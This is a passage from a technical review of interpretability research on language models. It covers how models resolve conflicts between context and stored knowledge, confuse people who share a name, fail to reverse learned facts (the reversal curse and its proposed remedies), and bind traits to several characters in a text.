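*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied a similar conflict in models that take images, using pictures that contradict common knowledge. A small group of attention heads in the upper layers largely determined whether the model followed the picture or its stored knowledge. Attention pushed the output toward the picture, while MLPs pushed it toward the stored answer, in line with earlier work on text. For text, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways a model can fail to follow the context. Attention heads can fail to retain what they copied from the context, or MLPs can overwrite it with stored knowledge.

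Labels such as "memory head" and "context head", which some researchers have given to individual heads, may be unreliable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) points out that the work proposing these labels used narrow datasets. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly, so changing one head may not reliably make a model follow either source. Some heads also store facts, so attention and MLPs are unlikely to divide cleanly into one for the text and the other for memory.

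In simple cases, when a text contradicts a fact the model has stored, the model usually follows the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which models given a fluent passage that contradicted their memory followed the passage 96% of the time. In its own experiments with a single source, four of five models followed the text in 97% to 100% of cases when the stored fact was uncertain and in 94% to 99% when it was certain. Models follow a passage less often when someone has swapped in a different name and changed nothing else, because the result is often incoherent.

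However, a model that stops giving its stored answer hasn't necessarily used the new one. The same paper cites an experiment in which six models stopped giving the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage was added, even an irrelevant one. A test of whether a story has bound a famous name to something new therefore has to check that the model gives the story's answer.

Context can also determine which stored fact is relevant without contradicting any of them. For example, a model may store who was president of France in 2010 and who was in 2020, and the date in the question determines which answer is right. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes for this in four open models. In one, the date changes the vector at the subject's last token, so that attention heads extract the attribute for that year. In the other,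 the last token of the prompt attends to the date directly, and MLPs there raise the score of the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the effects added up.

### Two people with one name

Lookup by name is hardest when several people share the name. The basketball player Michael Jordan and the computer scientist Michael Jordan share the same name tokens, so only other words can distinguish them. Those words can affect the vector at the name only if they come before it. In "Michael Jordan, the Berkeley professor", the description comes after the name, so the model has to correct for the basketball player's attributes at later tokens.

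Different entities whose names overlap can share a neuron. In Yona and colleagues' list for Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and reversing it impaired recall of both. Troy and Helen of Troy also shared a neuron, although it failed the causal test for Helen. The researchers measured each neuron at the last token of the name, which is the same in both pairs, so some of these neurons may respond more to a final word than to an identity.

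On the other hand, Obama's neuron still responded to most misspellings of his name, which a neuron for one exact word wouldn't do. This seems to conflict with the result for "Michael Joordan", where one extra letter was enough to activate the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B. The models may differ, or a model may link a misspelt name to the right person but still treat the name as unfamiliar. Running both tests on the same model would show which explanation is right.

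The resulting errors can be hard to spot. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or things on Wikipedia, and prompted models to write biographies. The models combined true statements about different people into one false biography. A fact-checker who looked up each sentence separately could find support for all of them.

Models can still confuse people who share a name when the text supplies the facts. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often merged the answers or left unclear which person each answer was about. The model has to bind each attribute to a person, but the name alone can't identify that person, which also makes retrieval by name unreliable.

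Tests of stored knowledge often avoid the ambiguity of shared names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) filters out names that are likely to belong to several people, while Li and Shi add a role, an employer and a field to each question. This is sensible for measuring what a model knows about one person, but high scores on these tests are little evidence of how well a model handles a shared name without identifying details.

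## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when a question gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Their exact definition is about probabilities. Suppose every training sentence about a person puts the name $n$ before the description $d$. The model has the reversal curse if, when it reads the description, the right name is no more probable than a random name $n_r$:

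$$P(n \mid d) \le P(n_r \mid d)$$

This is a stricter standard than giving a wrong answer. A model that ranked the right name tenth out of a thousand would answer wrongly but would still have learned something about the reverse direction.

### Invented people and famous parents

To control the order in which a model meets a fact, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 people the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, which gave the models a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

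| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since an exact match is harder for a long description than for a name.

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the right name was more probable than a random one, and found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. With 30 pairs per test they could have missed a small benefit, but in 11 of the 12 models the right name was slightly less probable on average than the random one. More training documents didn't help, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

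When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied, so its score on them in the original direction is 100% by construction. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the training text gave these facts, though most text about a celebrity's mother probably starts from the celebrity. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed the same gap. The celebrity test fits the reversal curse, but the tests on invented people are much better evidence for it.

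### Why the same models succeed in context

When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about an invented person in the prompt, GPT-3 models reversed it almost perfectly. Even the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.7% in both directions. That test was easy because the answer was in the sentence just before the question, so a model could copy it. But models also answer backward questions about long lists, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they use the reflexive pointer to do so.

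Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the context, but they fail when the fact is stored only in their weights. The fault must therefore be in what training stores or in how the model retrieves it. In the usual account of recall, the model collects an entity's stored attributes at the tokens of its name. If the model can retrieve a fact only through A's name, it can't use that fact to answer a question that mentions only B.

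A model relying on memory may answer only one of two equivalent questions, but a user who pastes the relevant document into the prompt can ask either one. People have some trouble with reversal too, for example when they recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as stark as the reversal curse.

The curse persists in more recent open models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Google's 2025 model Gemma-3 4B on three sets of new facts. With ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on reversed facts was near 0%. The 2024 model Llama-3.2-1B also scored near zero in an experiment published in February 2026.

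These are small models, and celebrity questions are a poor way to test larger ones. A bigger training set is more likely to contain a given fact in both orders, and the 2023 paper gave many people a reason to write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A fair test has to teach the model new facts in one order only and stop it from reasoning in writing, because a model that can generate candidate names can check each one in the direction it learned.

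### A fault in recall

Multiple-choice questions supply such candidates. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same kind of invented people. They then asked the models open questions and four-option questions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the models. For open questions, the score is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

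| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description can't produce the name from the description, but they can often pick it out from a list of options. The information is therefore in the weights, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the curse is a failure of backward recall.

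The models in the last row answered the open question almost perfectly, yet did no better than guessing when they had to choose the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact had a name as its subject in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. Starting from a name helps a model recall a fact only if the name came first when it learned the fact. One model attributed an underwater symphony to Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, and chose him, although it had learned that the composer was Uriah Hawthorne.

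This bias was hard to remove. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 3, and in other experiments added multiple-choice questions about other invented people, along with the answers. The models improved on the people in those questions but stayed near chance on the rest. So even a model with a usable link from description to name may not use it. These experiments show where recall breaks down, but they don't explain why training creates only one of the two links.

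### The order account

Next-token prediction may help explain the reversal curse, but it doesn't explain it alone. A model trained on "A is B" has to predict B after A, and nothing in that sentence trains it to predict A after B. However, raising the probability of B given A could also raise the probability of A given B.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show why it need not. Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector, and a matrix $\Theta$ gives the score of token $y$ after token $x$:

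$$\ell(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta\, y$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient descent on the pair $(x, y)$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the matrix by

$$\Delta\Theta = \eta\, x\,(y - \bar v)^\top, \qquad \bar v = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The score for the reverse direction is $y^\top\Theta x$, so the same step changes it by

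$$\Delta\,\ell(x \mid y) = \eta\,(y^\top x)\,\big((y-\bar v)^\top x\big)$$

If the vectors for $x$ and $y$ are at right angles, then $y^\top x = 0$ and the reverse score doesn't change. In the simplest case, each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the score of token $j$ after token $i$ is the matrix entry $\Theta_{ij}$, and the reverse score is a different entry, $\Theta_{ji}$.

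Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that, when this is so, the model's error on the forward pair can become arbitrarily small while its error on the reverse pair stays high, even if every other pair in the training data appears in both orders. They find the same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer under further simplifying assumptions.

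A rival explanation is that models don't know which relations are inverses of each other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families the text gave both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for the test families it gave only the first. They could then ask two questions:

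- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the question gives A and the answer is B, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation from training, but the question gives B and the answer is A.

In the best settings, accuracy was above 95% when the question needed the inverse relation in the original order, but far lower when the order was reversed. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they have no separate inverse to learn. The researchers also taught the models people's jobs in both orders, and there the gap almost disappeared.

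This is good evidence against the idea that models don't understand "father" and "son", at least for small models on templated text, though most results come from a single training run. It is weaker evidence about what "order" means. In the question the model can answer, A is still the person named in the input and B is still the person whose name it must produce. The study therefore doesn't show whether the problem is the sequence of words in training or a difference between how the model represents a person named in its input and a person whose name it predicts.

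If order is the problem, the direct remedy is to train on the reverse order too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added a reversed copy of the training text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and models did much better on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) instead compared training objectives. After training on sentences that put the description before the name, models were given the name and asked for the description. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, scored about 80%, and Llama scored 0%.

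### The binding account

Supplying the reverse direction makes reversal easier, but it doesn't show whether a model could infer that direction by itself. Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (ICLR 2026) that standard transformers can infer it if they don't have to deal with names.

In their first experiment, every person and relation was a single unit with its own learnable embedding vector. A fact was a triple such as (Tom, wife, Mary), and the model predicted the last item. The relations formed six inverse pairs. For one group of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the model could learn that the paired relations were inverses. For a separate group, it contained only one direction of each fact, and the model was tested on the other.

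Wang and Sun measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each test question: 1 if the model ranks the right entity first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever saved version of each model did best on the test. They are still high, and the models achieved them with ordinary next-item prediction and no reversed copies of the test facts.

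The result limits what the theorem about $\Theta$ can explain. The model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analyzed had fixed token vectors and no relation between the two items, while Wang and Sun's models had adjustable embeddings and a separate unit for each relation. Learning from left to right therefore makes the asymmetry likely but not inevitable.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Ten entities shared each token. When the model had 50,000 entities to learn the rule from, its accuracy on the reversed facts fell to 0.0%, whatever its depth. They propose two causes.

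#### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun call the first cause "inconsistency". When a model reads "Tom Smith", its lower layers combine the tokens into a vector that represents him. When it has to answer "Tom Smith", its upper layers form a vector that makes "Tom" the most probable next token. Ordinary training doesn't require these two vectors to be closely related.

If a model represents a person one way when reading their name and another way when predicting it, training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" links the input representation of Tom to the output representation of Mary. Answering who Mary's husband is requires a link from the input representation of Mary to the output representation of Tom, and the training sentence did not directly change either of those. A model with a single embedding per entity uses the same representation in both roles.

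#### How overlapping names mix

The other cause is entanglement. A transformer computes its vector for Tom Smith from his name, using weights that also process other names, rather than storing a vector for him that it can update independently.

Consider the last MLP that contributes to this computation, and ignore the residual connection and bias terms. Let $v_i$ be the vector that its neuron $i$ adds to the output. If Tom Smith's name activates the neurons by amounts $\alpha_i$ and another person's name activates them by $\beta_i$, the vectors for the two people are

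$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

Let $L$ be the training loss, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be its gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a shared vector $v_i$ has a part from each person:

$$\nabla_{v_i} L = \alpha_i\, g_a + \beta_i\, g_b$$

Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times this from every $v_i$. If the activations stay the same, Tom Smith's vector changes by

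$$\Delta a = -\eta\sum_i \alpha_i\,(\alpha_i\, g_a + \beta_i\, g_b) = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\, g_a \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\, g_b$$

The first term is what the model should learn about Tom Smith. The last term is what it should learn about the other person, multiplied by the overlap between their activations, $\alpha^\top\beta$.

Suppose one neuron responds to "Smith", one to "Tom" and one to "Stone". Tom Smith activates them as (1, 1, 0) and Tom Stone as (0, 1, 1). Then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\alpha^\top\beta = 1$, so Tom Smith's vector moves two parts in its own direction and one part in Tom Stone's. A training step that involves only Tom Stone also changes Tom Smith's vector. If the two names shared no neurons, the last term would be zero.

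The equation covers a single layer and a single step, but Wang and Sun expect the distortion to build up over many layers.

#### A remedy, and what it takes for granted

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a model with a recognition module that turns a name into one vector. The rest of the network predicts the vector that the same module produces for the answer's name, and it is trained to distinguish that vector from those of other entities in the same batch. This is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal representations instead of words. Because one module represents an entity in both roles, the model no longer has to connect two representations of Tom.

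This model did generalise to reversed facts, but its performance fell with more layers and with more entities sharing each token. With 20 entities per token, performance dropped to almost zero in some of the deeper models. Both trends fit the entanglement account.

Widening the network from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little. Replacing the recognition module with a memory layer, in which very few units respond to any one name, helped much more, even though a wide ordinary module had about as many effective parameters. This suggests that separation between names matters more than capacity. A memory layer in an otherwise standard transformer still failed, so separating the names is not enough while the two roles remain disconnected.

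Wang and Sun also tested the design on sets averaging up to 6,500 arithmetic facts, where a model must find the variable that has a calculated value. The design outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts, and standard transformers failed.

The remedy relies on information that a general language model wouldn't have. The designers knew where each entity's name ends in the text, so they could specify which vectors the network should match. They also knew that names and entities corresponded one to one. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the memory layer would impede learning if one entity had several names. The layer would also wrongly give two people called Michael Jordan the same vector.

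### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions could store a fact once and use it in either direction, or it could store "given A, answer B" and "given B, answer A" as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of each in models that had overcome the curse.

The researchers used two kinds of training. In masked language modelling, the model fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides. They did this mainly with BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters. For Gemma-3 4B, which reads only from left to right, they showed the model a copy of each fact with some words blanked out and trained it to produce the complete fact after it. The table shows accuracy on reversed facts whose reversed form was not in the training data. For the first set of facts, the researchers trained small models from scratch.

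| Facts | Filling in blanks | Left to right, with a blanked copy | Either method, never blanking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tokens | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training never required the models to recover the entity they would later have to give as the answer. The models still saw every fact, but their accuracy fell to zero on all three sets, as the order account would predict.

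To find out how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared MLP activations just before the models answered. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also did poorly at distinguishing reversals (steps from a fact to its reverse) from steps to other facts. In Gemma, it could not separate reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and in the blank-filling models its errors mostly involved steps to other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

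The evidence for this is fairly weak. At the point where the activations were measured, the model is about to output B for one question and A for the other, so the activations should differ even if both answers come from a single stored fact. The probes also detect only linear structure, as the paper acknowledges.

The conclusion also does not contradict Wang and Sun, who argue that training on both directions avoids the problem but leaves the two directions of a fact stored separately. Whether any kind of training can make a transformer store a fact once, for use in both directions, is still an open question.

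Editing offers a more decisive test. Suppose a model has learned both that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob's wife is Alice, and researchers change only the forward fact, so that Alice's husband is now Carl. If the model stores the marriage once, it should also name Alice as Carl's wife. If it stores the two directions separately, its answers in the reverse direction should not change.

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind in small models they had trained from scratch on synthetic family relations. Each edit changed who one person's husband was, by fine-tuning the MLP output weights of a single layer on one example. The edit carried over to the reverse fact and to other facts that depended on it in models that could infer reversed facts, but not in models with the reversal curse.

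The models that could reverse facts also had a particular internal structure. In a bilinear structure, each relation $r$ has a matrix $M_r$, and the score of a fact depends on both entities' vectors:

$$x^\top M_r\, y = y^\top M_r^\top x$$

The two sides are equal, so a model could use the same matrix, transposed, for the inverse relation. In the simple model with $\Theta$, by contrast, one matrix had to handle both directions, and the two scores were independent. An appendix to the bilinear paper reports that bilinear probes were accurate for every relation in the models without the curse and had near-zero accuracy in the models with it. Probes that represented a relation as a fixed shift from one entity to the other worked only for husbands and wives.

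These edits are the best evidence that a transformer can store a fact in a form it can use in both directions. They don't show that the bilinear structure causes this ability, because the two were only found in the same models, and text about synthetic families is much more regular than ordinary text. Making the same edit in Gemma-3 4B after training it with blanked copies would test the claim about separate entries far more directly than measuring distances between activations.

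### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to improve reversal in an ordinary left-to-right model without changing its architecture or reversing its training facts. They add sentences that are true by definition. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training data say:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (This appears six times.)
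- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples and tested it on reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is. They did the same with parents and children. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50% in both cases.

A simplified version of their theory shows how empty statements can help. For one couple, let a matrix hold how strongly the name in the question (columns: Alice, Bob) supports each name as the answer (rows: Alice, Bob):

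$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left entry is the forward fact, and the diagonal entries come from the identity statements. No training example sets $x$, the reverse fact. But in the one-layer model that they analyse, gradient descent favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is about 2.24 if $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, where both rows are the same, so the model fills in the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the training data don't set the diagonal either, and the norm is smallest when the diagonal entries and $x$ are all zero.

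The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work in the real language model, which learned to copy the name in the question and often answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Only the version with "Alice's husband" helped. It nearly states the reverse fact, but it describes Bob instead of naming him, so the model still has to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as the same person. This fits the inconsistency account well, because the added sentences connect two representations of one person.

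Accuracy also depended on the names, falling from almost 100% when each name was a one-token number to about 10% when names had three tokens. Longer names have more parts that can overlap, which fits the entanglement account, but they are also harder to produce correctly. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. It was 12% at one value and 55% at the best value, which the main experiments used.

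### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks in any order, and the reversal curse affects them much less. The usual explanation is that filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches the model to recover A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete, because the reversed sentence, "B is ___", puts B on the other side of the blank, and the model never trained on that arrangement.

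In their one-layer model, the support that B at position $j$ gives to the answer A at position $i$ is a product:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

The weights store $Y_{A,B}$, which measures how strongly B suggests A. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much of this reaches the blank. In models that represent position by rotating queries and keys, position affects only $\alpha_{i,j}$. Training on one arrangement of A and B therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use in the other arrangement, provided that the blank still attends to B.

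Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. When tested in the reverse order, diffusion models recovered the right letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while left-to-right models scored 0%. As predicted, accuracy also depended on how position was represented. In sequences of ten tokens, it was 11.5% when position was part of the token's vector, 43.1% when position was encoded with rotations, and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, the probability of the right answer in the reverse order also rose during training on one order, but it remained below the forward probability.

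In this explanation, the model uses $Y_{A,B}$ to get from B to A and a separate number, $Y_{B,A}$, to get from A to B, so no fact has to work in both directions. A diffusion model learns both numbers because training blanks out each name in turn. The two sentence orders share the association from B to A, which is compatible with the two entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues propose.

### Whether this is the same binding problem

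Wang and Sun use "binding" in the broad sense of Greff and colleagues, for any combination of information spread across a network. They distinguish perceptual binding, which forms a coherent representation from the input, from conceptual binding, which integrates long-term knowledge. They attribute the reversal curse to a failure of conceptual binding, and cite Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding IDs as evidence that transformers handle perceptual binding well. So even on their account, the curse is not a failure of the mechanism that links Alice to France and Bob to Thailand.

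The errors also differ, in that a model that fails to bind in context attaches an attribute to the wrong person, whereas a model with the reversal curse, under the inconsistency account, fails to recognise one person in two roles. The two abilities can differ greatly within one model. The smallest GPT-3 model reversed sentences in its prompt almost perfectly but showed no sign of reversing the ones it had learned in training.

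Entanglement has a closer counterpart in context. Models confuse two entities when their markers are too close together, and under the update equation, a model mixes what it learns about two people when their names activate the same neurons. But the first kind of interference happens while a model reads and the second while its weights change, so separating the markers better wouldn't prevent the second. The reversal curse therefore belongs to the binding problem only in the broad sense. To show a closer connection, researchers would need an intervention that affects both, such as a change in training that separates entities' markers in context and also improves the recall of reversed facts.

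## Keeping several characters apart

When a text describes several characters, a model has to avoid giving one character's traits to another. This is harder when a token holds facts about more than one character. In the lists that Bogdan and Lindsey studied in April 2026, tokens carried the previous character's trait as well as the current one's. The model uses that extra copy to answer some questions but not others.

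### Two characters at one token

Their prompts described eight characters for a story and asked for an opinion on them. Each description was four sentences long and hinted at one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. The researchers ran 10,000 of these prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the residual stream from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence.

An ordinary probe learns one code per trait. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that the model encodes "this character is patient" differently from "the previous character is patient", so they built a probe that can learn several codes, which they call slots:

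$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\right), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$, and $p_{e,t}$ gives the predicted probability of each trait for character $e$. Each matrix $W_k$ is a linear classifier that predicts traits from one slot, and all the characters share these classifiers. Each character has its own matrix $R_e$, which determines how much weight each slot gets when the probe predicts that character's trait.

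If the text describes Alice first and then Bob, the probe has to predict both characters' traits at every full stop in Bob's description. It can use a separate slot for each character. The researchers trained all the parts together and didn't specify what any slot should represent.

With four slots, two took on clear roles. The **current-entity slot** holds the trait of the character the text is describing, and the **prior-entity slot** holds the trait of the character just before. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It did much worse on earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable long afterwards. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy rose from 29.7% with one slot to 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

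The classifier weights for the two main slots were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The prior-entity slot also doesn't seem to be a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, because a rotation would leave the similarities between traits unchanged. If "patient" and "calm" were close together in one slot, they would be equally close in the other. But the two sets of similarities had a correlation of only 0.34. Noise in the fitted weights would lower both correlations, so the two slots may represent traits somewhat more similarly than these figures show.

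Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a similar overlap in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8b. Their texts gave each of two things one colour in reality and another in a painting. When one thing was mentioned again later, a probe at that mention could read the other thing's colours almost as well as those of the thing mentioned. The difference was 7 percentage points in one model and 9 in the other, and it disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Each text used all four possible colours, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which colours had occurred.

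#### When user and assistant take turns

Bogdan and Lindsey also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The slots were relative to the current turn. On an assistant turn, the current-entity slot held the assistant's character and the prior-entity slot held the user's. On the next turn, the two characters switched slots.

Another slot held characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described in earlier turns. The researchers found no slot reserved for the user or for the assistant. The traits of the user's characters stayed readable slightly longer than those of the assistant's, though, perhaps because training teaches a model to base its replies on what the user wrote. The results did not clearly change when the two speakers described themselves instead of invented characters.

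The extra slots varied between model families, while the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared in every setup.

### Present but not always used

To find out what the prior-entity copy is for, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists of six characters, with sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They changed the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens and measured the effect on four kinds of question, with 200 prompts for each.

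| Question | Effect of changing the copy at the next character's tokens |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Moves the answer to another name |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Makes "yes" more likely |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | None |

For the first question, the original order was Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine. A second prompt swapped Alice and Carol, so David came right after Alice. Copying the vectors for Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first shifted the model towards answering "David". The effect was larger when keys were copied than when values were. This suggests attention finds the answer by matching a token marked "the previous character is Alice", much as an induction head finds the word that followed an earlier one.

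For the question about opposites, patching would have carried over any conflict the model had already detected, so the researchers instead added a vector at Bob's trait word, "cool". The vector replaced "the previous character is tall" with "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. The edits had these effects at the input to the MLPs but not at the keys and values, so the MLPs at Bob's tokens probably compare the two traits.

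The other two questions are about a single character. When the researchers gave Bob's tokens the information that the previous character was tall, the model still didn't report that anyone was tall. Swapping the copies also didn't change which name the model gave for the tall character. Changing Alice's own tokens affected both answers.

Ignoring the copy may help the model. An attention head that searched for "tall" and also matched the copy could attend to Bob's tokens and retrieve his name. Because the two slots use nearly unrelated codes, a head can respond to one and not the other.

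However, Alice's own tokens were available in all these tests, and the model may have used them even if it could also use the copy. Blocking attention to those tokens would show whether the model can use the copy instead.

### Two bindings on one word

Some sentences seem to require two bindings at the same token. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences like these:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

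The model then had to complete "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word, in this case "drinks". The model can't store the object at either name, because the object comes later in the text. The word "food" is the first place where the model can link either Alice or Bob to the food.

The test used 100 pairs of sentences with four questions each. A model that could store only one binding per object would still do fairly well. Suppose it keeps the nearer one each time, that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks, and guesses between the two objects otherwise:

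| Question | Stored binding | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob consume? | Yes | 100% |
| What does Alice consume? | Yes | 100% |
| What does Alice prepare? | No | 50% |
| What does Bob prepare? | No | 50% |

The average is 75%, so Bogdan and Lindsey don't count scores up to that level as success.

Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly gave wrong answers, and so did older closed models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, mostly succeeded. There seem to be no published results on these sentences for later models.

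Two control wordings expressed the same facts without putting two bindings on one word. When each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were nearly perfect. When the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), models also did much better, because they could store each binding at a different name.

The results fit a limit of one usable binding per token, but the wording could also cause some of the errors. Sentences in which two subjects and two verbs share one object at the end are fairly rare, and a model may misread them even if it can use more than one binding per token. A fairer control would use an equally rare construction that needs only one binding per token.

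The success of the newest models is also hard to interpret. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might store each name and verb as a combined vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots, or move one of the bindings to the next token. The models could also work by elimination. In these sentences each person does one thing with the food and the other with the drinks, so a model can derive all four answers from just the fact that Bob consumes food. Adding a third person and a third object, with some actions left out, would make elimination much harder.

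The test doesn't allow written reasoning. With it, a model could first rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones, so that each binding had its own token.

### Mix-ups in ordinary tasks

Models often mix up people in tests closer to everyday use, but few of those tests show that binding is the cause. Evidence for a binding error would be strong if the text made clear who was meant and the model gave a wrong answer that was true of someone else in the text. Even then, the model may have bound the fact correctly but answered wrongly because of another cue.

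#### Pronouns

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how models keep track of which pronoun belongs to which character. In a typical text, a technician goes by "they" and then a customer goes by "she". The last sentence returns to the technician and leaves a gap for the pronoun, which should be "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician will choose "he". In earlier work with these texts, adding one sentence about a second person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no mistakes.

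Trinley and colleagues patched ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found evidence for all three influences. They then fitted a formula for the score of each pronoun $a$, similar to the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues had used for lists:

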